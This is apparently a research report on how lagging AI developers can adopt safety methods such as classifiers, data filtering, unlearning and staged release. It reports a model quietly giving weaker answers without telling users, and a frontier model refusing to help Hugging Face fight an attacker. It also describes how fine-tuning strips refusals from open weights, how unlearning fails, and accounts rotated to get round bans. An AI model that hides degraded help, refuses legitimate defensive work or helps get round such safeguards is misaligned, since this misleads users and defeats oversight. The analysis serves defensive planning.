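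Frontier developers also need a reason to look for savings. Anthropic ran its classifiers on every request, so cutting their overhead from 23.7% to about 1% was worth a great deal. A company that spends a large sum once per model on a safety investigation, and has plenty of computing power, has much less reason to make the procedure cheaper. Followers may then have to reduce the cost themselves.

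AI could shorten the cost-reduction stage. Kramár and colleagues used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to write and test about 2,500 probe designs, and it closed roughly half the gap between their starting design and the best performance they thought possible. This worked because they could score each design automatically, though they had to keep correcting the scoring when AlphaEvolve exploited mistakes in it. AI would help less with a method whose success is hard to measure, and a cheaper version of such a method might stop working without anyone noticing.

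For a new method with no history, 12 to 18 months is a reasonable first estimate if followers must build a separate model or collect new training data. About 5 months is realistic if the developer releases working code, or once someone finds a much simpler procedure. If expert judgement is the main expense, it would be safer to plan as though no affordable version will arrive within the lag.

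## Listing what a method needs that only frontier developers have

Those estimates apply only to methods that followers could run if the price were low enough. Some methods also need a *frontier-only asset*, something that only frontier developers have. A cheaper version does little for a follower who lacks that asset, so it is worth checking whether a method needs one before spending a year adapting it.

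### How to audit a method

The audit has four steps:

1. List everything that people use to build, test, run and repair the method. Researchers usually write most about building it, so the rest takes more digging.
2. Pick one kind of laggard and write down what it would use in place of each item.
3. Rebuild the method with one substitute at a time and measure how much protection is left.
4. Rebuild it with all the substitutes together, because the losses can compound. A weaker helper model may write poorer training examples, for instance, and less experienced testers may then miss the gaps.

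A simple measure for the last two steps is

share kept = (protection with substitute − protection without the method) ÷ (protection with the original − protection without the method).

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked about 95% of automated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. If a follower's version blocked 60%, it would keep (60 − 14) ÷ (95 − 14), or 57%, of the added protection. This comparison is fair only if both versions refuse the same share of harmless requests, since a substitute could otherwise score well by refusing almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their designs to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat before comparing them. WildChat is a public collection of chatbot exchanges, so followers can use it too.

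Here are the first two steps for Anthropic's classifiers:

| Input | What Anthropic used | What a follower could use |
|---|---|---|
| A model to train as the classifier | Small Claude models | A small open-weight model |
| Training examples | Examples that its own models wrote | Examples that an open model writes |
| Harmless traffic | WildChat and real customer traffic | WildChat, and its own traffic if it hosts a model |
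| Attack testing | Over 1,700 hours of human testing for the final design, plus internal collections of attacks | Paid testers and published attacks |
| A model without safeguards, to judge how harmful an answer is | Its own model | Its own model |
| The power to stop an answer partway | Its own servers | Its own servers, but nothing on downloaded copies |

A closed fast follower has a workable substitute in every row, and the main unknown is how good the training examples would be. An open-weight developer has one in every row except the last.

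Measuring the losses is harder than listing the inputs. Human testers found two serious weaknesses in one of Anthropic's designs over 226,000 queries, and five in another over 569,000. Those counts are too small to detect a modest loss, and repeating the testing for every substitute would be very expensive. Automated attacks make more sense for the third step, with human testers saved for the fourth.

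### Control over how the model is served

A company that serves its own model can see patterns across thousands of conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played most of the available matches. It sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the charges to users, so training the model to refuse would have done little. Anthropic could trace the accounts to one operation and ban them, which nobody could have done if the operators had been running a downloaded model.

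Monitoring may also deter attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used hosted frontier models risked exposing their techniques and targets, which helped limit their use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them an alternative. Anthropic's own cases suggest that the deterrent was weak for some attackers. A group it links to Russian intelligence used Claude at every stage of its operations, and a criminal group used one stolen access key for about three weeks. Both groups eventually lost their access, so the power to ban accounts may matter more than deterrence.

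Developers who lose control over serving also lose layers of protection. Bengio and colleagues sort safeguards into those that developers apply in training, in the product and after deployment, and recommend using all three because each is unreliable alone. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts, only 0.1% get through. If only the training layer is left, 10% get through, a hundred times as many. Real layers tend to fail on some of the same requests, so the actual difference is smaller.

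Casper and colleagues review several ways to publish part of a model while keeping some control, none of which is an open-weight release in the usual sense. A developer can keep a few of the model's layers on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without them. However, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down. A developer can also encrypt the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it, but current techniques handle models with tens of millions of parameters, which is thousands of times too small.

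A more practical compromise is hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model on their own data while the provider can still monitor their use and revoke their access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends it as a stage before full release. Thinking Machines is an American company that sells such a service and publishes open-weight models. This stage gives the developer time to learn about misuse, but that control ends when the weights are released.

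### How Concordia AI and Z.AI replace practices that assume control

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 is in effect an audit for this one asset. Tse and colleagues started from an earlier framework for frontier models and went through its six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. At each stage they looked for practices that rely on the developer to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. They then proposed versions that an open-weight developer could carry out. The main changes are these:

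| Practice that assumes control | Adapted practice |
|---|---|
| Test the model with its filters and refusals in place | Test the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by training them further |
| Manage intermediate risks by checking customers and filtering requests | Reduce risks before release, then release in stages or only to approved users |
| Monitor customers for misuse | Look for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and modified versions that people have posted publicly |
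| Rely on the developer's own risk committees | Set up similar bodies at companies that host, modify or build on the model |
| Withdraw a model that turns out to be too dangerous | Suspend the release beforehand, or help the rest of society respond afterwards |

The first replacement is the most convincing, because the developer already has everything needed to carry it out. Thinking Machines did something similar when it trained versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did.

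The other replacements recover less. Tse and colleagues accept that with indirect monitoring, the developer cannot see most use. Several of the changes also rely on other organisations to do the work, and they may not do it. For example, the websites that distribute models could check who downloads them, but people often re-upload modified versions without the original restrictions on use.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks for lack of evidence that open release makes it worse, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. They still keep the earlier framework's red lines (unacceptable outcomes) for loss of control. They also want developers to disclose whether safety monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answers, since the reasoning could contain a harmful plan even when the answers are acceptable.

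This leaves a gap for anyone auditing alignment methods. Open release makes a bad model harder to withdraw, even if it doesn't make a model more likely to escape control, and the framework doesn't explain what that means for alignment. The problem is probably milder than it is for safeguards, because people who run a downloaded agent have good reason to monitor it. The developer can therefore supply a monitor and expect some of them to use it. It is harder to reach thousands of separate operators when someone finds a fault.

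### A stronger or more trusted helper

Many safety methods use a second model to judge answers, write training examples or watch for bad behaviour. A frontier developer can choose this model because it is strong or because it is *trusted*, meaning the developer has good reason to believe it won't deceive them. A follower can download an open model or rent a closed one.

Open models already serve as helpers in training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. A small follower can easily find an open model stronger than its own, but the developer of the best open model will have a helper that is at most about as capable as the model it is supposed to supervise.

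A follower can download a helper model, but it is harder to know whether to trust it. According to Bengio and colleagues, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to a particular prompt, and a follower can rarely inspect a helper's training data. Tse and colleagues warn that applications built on the same few base models share those models' flaws. A helper built on the same base as the model it monitors may have the same blind spots.

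#### What the rental terms forbid

Renting a frontier model would give other developers a strong enough model, but the terms of service restrict how they can use its output. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from using output to develop competing AI models, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms*, in wording that goes back to 2023, let customers train classifiers on output as long as they don't distribute or sell them to others. Under that wording, a closed fast follower could probably train a private classifier on OpenAI's output and use it on its own servers, but an open-weight developer could not publish the same classifier alongside its model. OpenAI's definition of the exception may have changed, so a developer would need to check the current terms before relying on it.

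Anthropic's clause covers more. The company's *K12 terms*, for schools, forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same clause from Anthropic's general commercial terms. The clause covers any use of Claude to build a rival product, so it might even forbid a follower from having Claude grade its model's safety tests. A modifier that adapts a model for hospital paperwork isn't competing with Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have this problem.

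Chinese followers have even less choice, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Some have used it anyway. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts and used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter its training data, and that Xiaomi also used Claude as a judge. Anthropic competes with both and is the only source for these details, but if they are right, followers value a strong judge enough to break the rules to use one. A safety method can't depend on such access, because Anthropic bans the accounts it finds. Anthropic also points out that its safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on Claude's outputs.

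#### What a rented helper will not do

A follower that has permission to rent a model may still get less help than it expects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models. The document Anthropic published with the model, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, gives building pretraining pipelines as an example of the restricted work and estimates that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first, Fable still answered when the limits applied, but less effectively and without telling users. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible.

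Hidden limits of this kind would spoil an audit, because a follower that got poor results could not tell whether the method needed a stronger helper or the limits had weakened the helper's output. Visible limits can still obstruct safety work, because the filter that removes dangerous material from training data is part of a pretraining pipeline.

Ordinary refusals can also hinder safety work. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest website for sharing open models, was fighting off an attacker. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company turned to GLM 5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Training a classifier involves similar material, because it requires realistic examples of dangerous requests and answers. A weaker open model that complies may be more useful for producing these examples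 than a stronger model that refuses.

#### How much a weaker supervisor loses

OpenAI researchers tested weak supervisors directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label examples, trained a much stronger model on those labels, and measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities the stronger one recovered. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks. The results were much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where the stronger model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

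The second result is more worrying because preference prediction is closer to what alignment training needs. But GPT-2 and GPT-4 are much further apart than a follower's model and the best open helper would be. The researchers also used tasks whose correct answers they already knew, and they did not test whether the stronger model would deceive its supervisor.

A weak supervisor can do well when it only has to recognise something. In one design, Cunningham and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, to guard the much stronger Claude Opus 4. Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query as in the previous generation of classifiers, although the comparison includes only two weaknesses in the new design. Spotting instructions for making a nerve agent takes less ability than judging which of two long research plans is more honest. A follower should therefore worry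 less about having a weak supervisor when it builds a classifier than when it uses a method that depends on difficult judgements.

### Control of initial training

Filtering the training data is the clearest example of a method that needs this asset. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. But a modifier can't use this method, because the original developer has already trained the model. A modifier also can't rule out that someone planted malicious documents in the data.

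Control of initial training helps less if a model gains dangerous skills later. According to Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. It scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.AI says its hacking ability developed faster than expected. To filter the base's training data, Z.AI would have had to act before it trained the base for GLM-5.2, which it released about two months before GLM-5.3. Even then, the filter might have failed, because the later training could have taught the model the same skills.

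### Computing power and private data

Frontier developers have the resources to repeat work that fails. This matters for data filters because a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Counting that risk, a filter takes somewhere between 1% of a training run's compute and a whole second run, and a follower short of chips may not be able to risk the second run.

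Testing how easily people can remove safeguards also takes a lot of compute, because the results depend on the attack's settings. Trying every combination of five learning rates, four training lengths, three training algorithms and five datasets takes 300 runs. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and say that nobody yet knows which combinations a developer can safely skip. Research that identified those combinations would help followers more than frontier developers, who have the compute for more runs.

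Private data consists mostly of records of how people use and attack a model. Anthropic tested its final classifier design on real customer traffic and found that it flagged only 0.05% of exchanges. It set the first stage of an earlier design to catch the vast majority of attacks in its internal collections. WildChat is a fair substitute for ordinary conversations, but a company can't use it to measure how often a classifier would interrupt its customers' unusual work.

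Followers that host their models have their own usage data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one of its models partly to collect sessions from developers around the world. Collections of successful attacks are harder to replace, because publishing them would also help attackers. Frontier developers could share them privately with followers they trust. Open-weight developers also never see what people do with downloaded copies, so even the developer of a popular model may learn little about misuse.

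### Specialists, outside evaluators and time

A follower that can persuade outsiders to test its model doesn't need to employ every kind of specialist. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise a test. Inkling was not at the frontier, so at least some followers can get this kind of help. But testers have limited staff and might not be able to help every developer with a strong model.

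Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders deep access, since anyone can then examine the weights and activations. Thinking Machines credits this openness for much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are. At a closed company, outsiders need an invitation to get the same access. But discoveries made after release can only improve the next open model, so the developer still needs to give some testers full access before release.

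That takes time before release, and how much time there is depends partly on the developer. Axios reports that Z.AI planned to use its two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. Two weeks is short for a government assessment. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. If an assessment of GLM-5.3 had started when the delay began and taken as long, it would have ended about a week after the weights were released.

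A frontier developer can sometimes delay a release for months because it has few close rivals. A follower often has several competitors with similar models and may lose customers each week it waits. A closed follower loses less by hurrying than an open-weight one because it can fix its model after release.

### Who lacks what

The table shows which assets each kind of laggard has. "Partly" means that laggards of that kind have a weaker substitute, or that only the richer ones have the asset.

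| Asset | Open-weight developer | Closed fast follower | Modifier | Does it get easier to obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over serving | Lacks it once the weights are out | Has it | Has it only for copies it runs | Never, for copies already out |
| A stronger or trusted helper | Partly | Partly | Partly, with fewer limits on renting | Yes for a given strength, less so for trust |
| Control of initial training | Has it | Has it | Lacks it | Never, for an existing model |
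| Spare computing power | Partly | Partly | Mostly lacks it | Yes |
| Private usage and testing data | Partly, from its own service | Partly, from its own service | Mostly lacks it | Slowly |
| Specialists and outside evaluators | Partly | Partly | Mostly lacks them | Slowly |
| Time before release | Has it if it will wait | Has it, and can also fix the model later | Only before publishing its own version | Only by choice |

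The timing rule still applies to computing power and helper models. A method that needs a helper as strong as today's best closed model will probably be within reach of open-weight developers in 4 to 6 months, when an open model catches up. But waiting doesn't help if a method needs a helper stronger than the model it supervises, because the best open model improves along with the best open helper.

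Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer permanently loses control over how the model is served, however cheap classifiers and chips become. An open-weight developer whose protection against deliberate misuse depends on this control should immediately start looking for a method that doesn't need it. Modifiers similarly can't control initial training, although they can choose a base model whose developer filtered the training data.

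A few of the missing assets depend mostly on what frontier developers decide. Anthropic's terms already allow it to approve exceptions, so it could let followers use Claude to grade safety tests or write training examples for classifiers. OpenAI could let followers publish classifiers trained on its output. The companies would have to check that followers weren't using this permission to copy their models' other abilities, which would be hard. But with permission, a follower could get a strong helper months before an open model caught up.

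## Building safeguards into weights that anyone can modify

An open-weight developer loses control over how its model is served, so its protection against misuse has to be in the weights or take effect before their release. Developers usually choose refusal training, which takes little time or money but is very easy to undo.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers train a finished model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around the model's existing capabilities. Removing the refusals takes far less training than teaching the model the subject would.

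Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training. Many people have removed safeguards from open-weight models. In the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Because removing refusals from a more capable model exposes more dangerous capability, refusals become a less adequate safeguard as followers catch up.

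Harmless customisation can weaken refusals too. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 20,000 discharge letters. The training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on those letters, none of which contains a refusal, so nothing stops the adjustments from damaging the model's refusals. The hospital probably wouldn't notice, because the model's letters would improve. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change to a model's training, and people who modify models could do the same. The hospital could test the model on the same set of harmful requests before and after customisation, and repeat the refusal training if the model complied with more of them afterwards.

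Refusal training is still worth doing. Every kind of lagging developer has the resources to add it, even at the last minute, and it stops people who would misuse a model but won't look for a modified copy. However, it can't be the main protection for a capability that would be dangerous even if only a few determined people used it.

### Filtering the initial training data

A developer can instead remove hazardous documents before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, which they filtered for some models and left unfiltered for one.

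O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. This search takes little compute, and it flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A small classifier can then examine the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier as a precaution and removed every flagged document. In a shorter final phase, they tried filtering with and without the classifier, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

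The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The share should be smaller for a flagship model, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation for training also grows with the size of the model. With the same text and a model ten times as large, it would be under 0.1%. The loss of harmless documents may matter more than the added computation. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but a model trained on almost no virology won't be very useful to virologists.

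O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models still substantially resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

That is a large improvement on other methods, but it still isn't much of an obstacle. The attack used about 0.05% as much text as the original training. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they say it is unclear how hard an attacker would find it to collect suitable text. Size gives the biggest models some extra protection. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. Tse and colleagues think the need for hardware and expertise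 limits tampering with such models to well-resourced groups, though one group can share its modified copy with everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous material in its prompt, which a user could supply by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search tool. This is the main weakness of filtering, and how much it matters depends on the user. A novice, the person biological safeguards are mainly meant to stop, may not know which papers to look for, as a trained biologist would. Casper and colleagues suspect that a filtered model with a search tool would also search badly, since human experts search their own subjects better than outsiders do, but they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering works best against novices, though that advantage could shrink as models get better at research in unfamiliar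 subjects.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to bigger models. The unfiltered model in the experiment scored only about 50% on a four-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gets 25%, so the filter had little knowledge to keep out. Casper and colleagues say that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need stricter filters. They also cite a test by OpenAI in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. Model cards (the documents developers publish with their models) rarely state how much data a filter removed, so it is hard to tell why the filtering failed. From the evidence so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does not durably change general behaviour, such as a model's toxicity or willingness to refuse.

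### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter than biology because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot has measured how filtering affected the hacking skills of a model close to the frontier, and Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

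Moonshot then tested the model on building exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
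| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, cancelling about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added. That fraction is slightly unfair to Moonshot, since a point is harder to gain near 100% than in the middle of the scale. The odds of solving a task were 1 to 2 for Kimi K3 and 4.3 to 1 for the released model, and would have been 9.5 to 1 without the removal. On a logarithmic scale of odds, which allows for this difference in difficulty, the removal cancelled about 27% of the gain.

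Moonshot made that gain in about three months, so the removal set the model's hacking skills back by roughly two to four weeks. More generally,

delay gained = ability removed ÷ pace of improvement.

A filter that removes a fixed amount of ability delays when a follower's model crosses the hazard threshold, and the delay halves if the pace of progress doubles. To keep its models below the threshold permanently, a developer would have to remove more ability from each new model than from the last, or remove something that general skill can't replace.

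The effect was so small for two likely reasons. First, Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. Second, hacking overlaps with programming. A model that can find and fix a subtle bug has most of what it needs to exploit one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the model's debugging ability. Filtering earlier would have dealt with the first problem but probably not the second. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the cases where it is still an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from useful ones.

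The same base model scored 90.5% with the security data included, and someone with a similar collection of data could train the released model back towards that level. Nobody seems to have published how much training this would take. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test for the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. By that standard, 90.5% is a better guide to the risk than 81%.

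The removal can also be seen more favourably. DeepSeek's open model already scored 85.7%, so the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would have raised the best score among downloadable models by about 5 points, while the released version didn't raise it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot ranks the model behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

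But a policy like this doesn't stop a model from crossing a fixed hazard threshold, because the permitted level rises whenever the closed frontier does. If Moonshot always kept to three months, the policy would in effect guarantee a minimum lag for its models, which would help anyone planning around it. That lag would be shorter than the four months recommended above for open-weight safeguards.

### Removing knowledge after training

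A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can try to remove it by *unlearning*, which means further training designed to make the model forget. Let R(θ) be the model's average error on ordinary text when its weights are θ, and F(θ) its average error on hazardous text. In its simplest form, unlearning looks for weights that minimise

R(θ) − λF(θ),

where λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up. Because of the minus sign, the training pushes the error on hazardous text up while keeping the error on everything else down.

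*Circuit breaking*, one of the methods that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, works on the model's activations instead of its errors. Let h₀ be the activations that a text produced before this training and h the activations it produces afterwards. For ordinary text x and hazardous text y, the method minimises

‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ + λ max(0, cos(h(y), h₀(y))).

The first term keeps the processing of ordinary text unchanged. The cosine in the second term is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore changes the processing of hazardous text until it no longer resembles the original.

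Neither formula includes an attacker. *Tamper-resistant training* adds one by simulating attacks while it trains the defence. If a(θ) stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them using attack a, the developer minimises

R(θ) − λ E[F(a(θ))],

where E is the average over the simulated attacks. The error on hazardous text now has to stay high after the attack as well as before it. This is expensive, because each step of training has to contain several steps of simulated attack. O'Brien and colleagues used a cheaper variant that disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights, with four attack steps for every training step. They left out one well-known method of the full kind because it was costly and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

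Researchers usually state a defence's resistance as the amount of fine-tuning it survives, measured in examples or steps. A *step* is one update of the weights, normally calculated from a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. With 32 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps, so some of the apparent drop may come only from the change of units.

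Measured robustness also depends on which attacks are tested. Casper and colleagues report that leading unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that a defence can hold against one kind of attack and fail against another. A developer that trains a model against a few simulated attacks, then tests it against similar ones, will make the defence look stronger than it is. Outside testers can keep changing the attack until one works, as a real attacker would.

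The same caution applies to filtering, since the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the researchers who designed the filter. Tse and colleagues cite other studies that also found filtered models much harder to retrain, and outsiders can check the figure because O'Brien and colleagues have released their models and code. Outsiders will probably find an attack that lowers it, but it starts much higher than the other figures.

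Unlearning seems to fail because it hides knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues cite cases in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, unrelated to the removed subject, brought the knowledge back. If unrelated data can do this, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters could accidentally restore a dangerous ability.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking can stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can benefit from both methods, but none of the defences they tested survived an attack that combined further training with such information in the prompt. They also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs by training models on invented documents, and reported negative results. A newer idea is to confine selected abilities to separate modules during initial training and leave those modules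 out of the release. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Publishing the weights last

Staged release, in which a developer hosts a model itself before publishing the weights, needs no new research. Z.AI and Moonshot have both used it.

According to news coverage, Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launching the model on 14 August, but the evidence for this delay is limited. Tse and colleagues confirm that Z.AI released the model in stages, but not how long the stages lasted. Their reference for the staged release is Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, which came before the weights were released. Two weeks is a reasonable working figure, give or take a few days.

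Moonshot began serving Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. At launch, it had promised to publish them by that date, whereas Z.AI made publication depend on finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI's approach is better, because a public deadline puts pressure on a company to release the weights regardless of what its testers find.

Two weeks is long enough to repair refusals, or for defenders to use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but far too short to retrain a base model. If testers discover that the data filter failed, the developer can only withhold the weights or publish them anyway, so a staged release is a safeguard only if the developer is prepared to withhold them.

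Attackers can also wait for the weights to be released. Someone who expects to have them in two weeks has little reason to try anything on a service that keeps records, so the hosted stage is more likely to reveal accidents and careless misuse than serious plans. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering fine-tuning at this stage should leave customers' training data unrestricted to see what people would do with the open model. That would catch more careless users, but a patient attacker would still stay away.

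Hosting a model before releasing its weights has a modest financial cost for a company that already runs a service. While the weights are private, everyone who wants the model has to pay its developer, so a longer hosted stage could be profitable. The greater risk is that a rival publishes first. A month-long hosted stage would leave time for a government assessment like CAISI's and also add a month to the open-weight lag.

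### What a follower must decide before training

The methods differ most in how early a developer has to choose them:

| Method | Main cost | Who can use it | Latest time to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A short fine-tuning run | All laggards | Just before release |
| Filtering initial data | About 1% of training compute or less, and some harmless documents | Open-weight developers and closed followers; modifiers can only choose a filtered base | Before initial training |
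| Filtering later data and practice tasks | Some skill in related work, such as defensive security | Anyone who does the later training | Before that stage |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | A fine-tuning run, and some general ability | All laggards | After training |
| Tamper-resistant training | Several times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning, and often fluency | Laggards with spare compute | After training |
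| Staged release | Hosting, and weeks of delay | Open-weight developers, and modifiers that host their own version | Before anyone downloads the weights |

Filtering training data has the best evidence of resistance to modification, but developers have to choose it earlier than any other method, so waiting for frontier results is risky. Suppose a follower trains a new base model every six months, Moonshot's usual interval between major releases, and training takes four months. If a frontier developer publishes a better filter the day before training starts, the first protected model comes out four months later. If the filter appears a week after training starts, the follower has to wait almost six months to train the next base model, which comes out about 10 months after the filter. If base models were a year apart, as chip shortages might require for some Chinese developers, the delay could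 be as long as 16 months.

With a 4-month lag and no head start, the filter is ready in time only if it is released at exactly the right moment. In practice it may be worse, because developers often build several releases on one base model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, as do Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a developer that misses one chance to filter may build more than one release on the unfiltered base.

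Followers can test a filter now on small models of their own. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token), training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models takes about 16,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed. Their filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of those chips. At $3 per chip-hour, training and filtering together would cost less than $60,000. Such a test would expose a badly designed filter before the expensive training starts, though it wouldn't prove that a filter that passes will work in a flagship model. For biology, a follower could start with the code O'Brien and colleagues have published.

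## Aligning models with little money and imperfect execution

Alignment training has to work for developers who are short of money, in a hurry or not very interested, although, unlike misuse safeguards in the weights, it rarely has to withstand deliberate removal. Shlegeris describes an extreme case in *Ten people on the inside*. Ten employees of an AI company worry seriously about misalignment, and the company tolerates their work because stopping them would be more trouble. Their methods have to be cheap. They also have to be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will reverse anything that makes their own work harder. A method can still be complicated if one team handles all the complexity.

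Shlegeris imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, which commenters disputed. A share proportional to headcount would be about 1%, since the company has about 1,000 researchers. One commenter argued for more, because some of the team's projects, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would also appeal to colleagues who don't care about misalignment. Rohin Shah would lower the 1% to about 0.3%, since the company presumably values the team's work less than other research. Shah added that the figure matters little, because a team could do useful work with 0.3%. That seems right for the methods below. If a follower had 5,000 chips, 0.3% would be 15 chips, or almost 11,000 chip-hours a month.

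The more important dispute is over whether useful safety measures can leave everyone else's work untouched. Shah thinks "approximately zero useful things" do, because production systems are complicated and whoever adds a measure has to ask people for information. Someone suggested in reply that this reflects Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah allowed one partial exception for reviewing records of the company's internal AI use afterwards, especially if the review also produces something the company wants. Another commenter suggested safety measures that improve the main product.

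A more realistic requirement is that a method disturb other people's work only once, briefly and at a single point. Extra training data comes close, because the safety team can prepare a file by itself and ask a colleague to add it to the mix.

### Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI

Language models read a great deal of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and they may learn to expect an AI to act that way. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether different reading changes the behaviour. The researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each offering an AI a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. For 2,671 of the questions, they had language models write thousands of news articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a similar choice, acts well and has reasons for doing so. They then trained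 models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with these documents making up about 1% of the text. This is how often each model chose the bad action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
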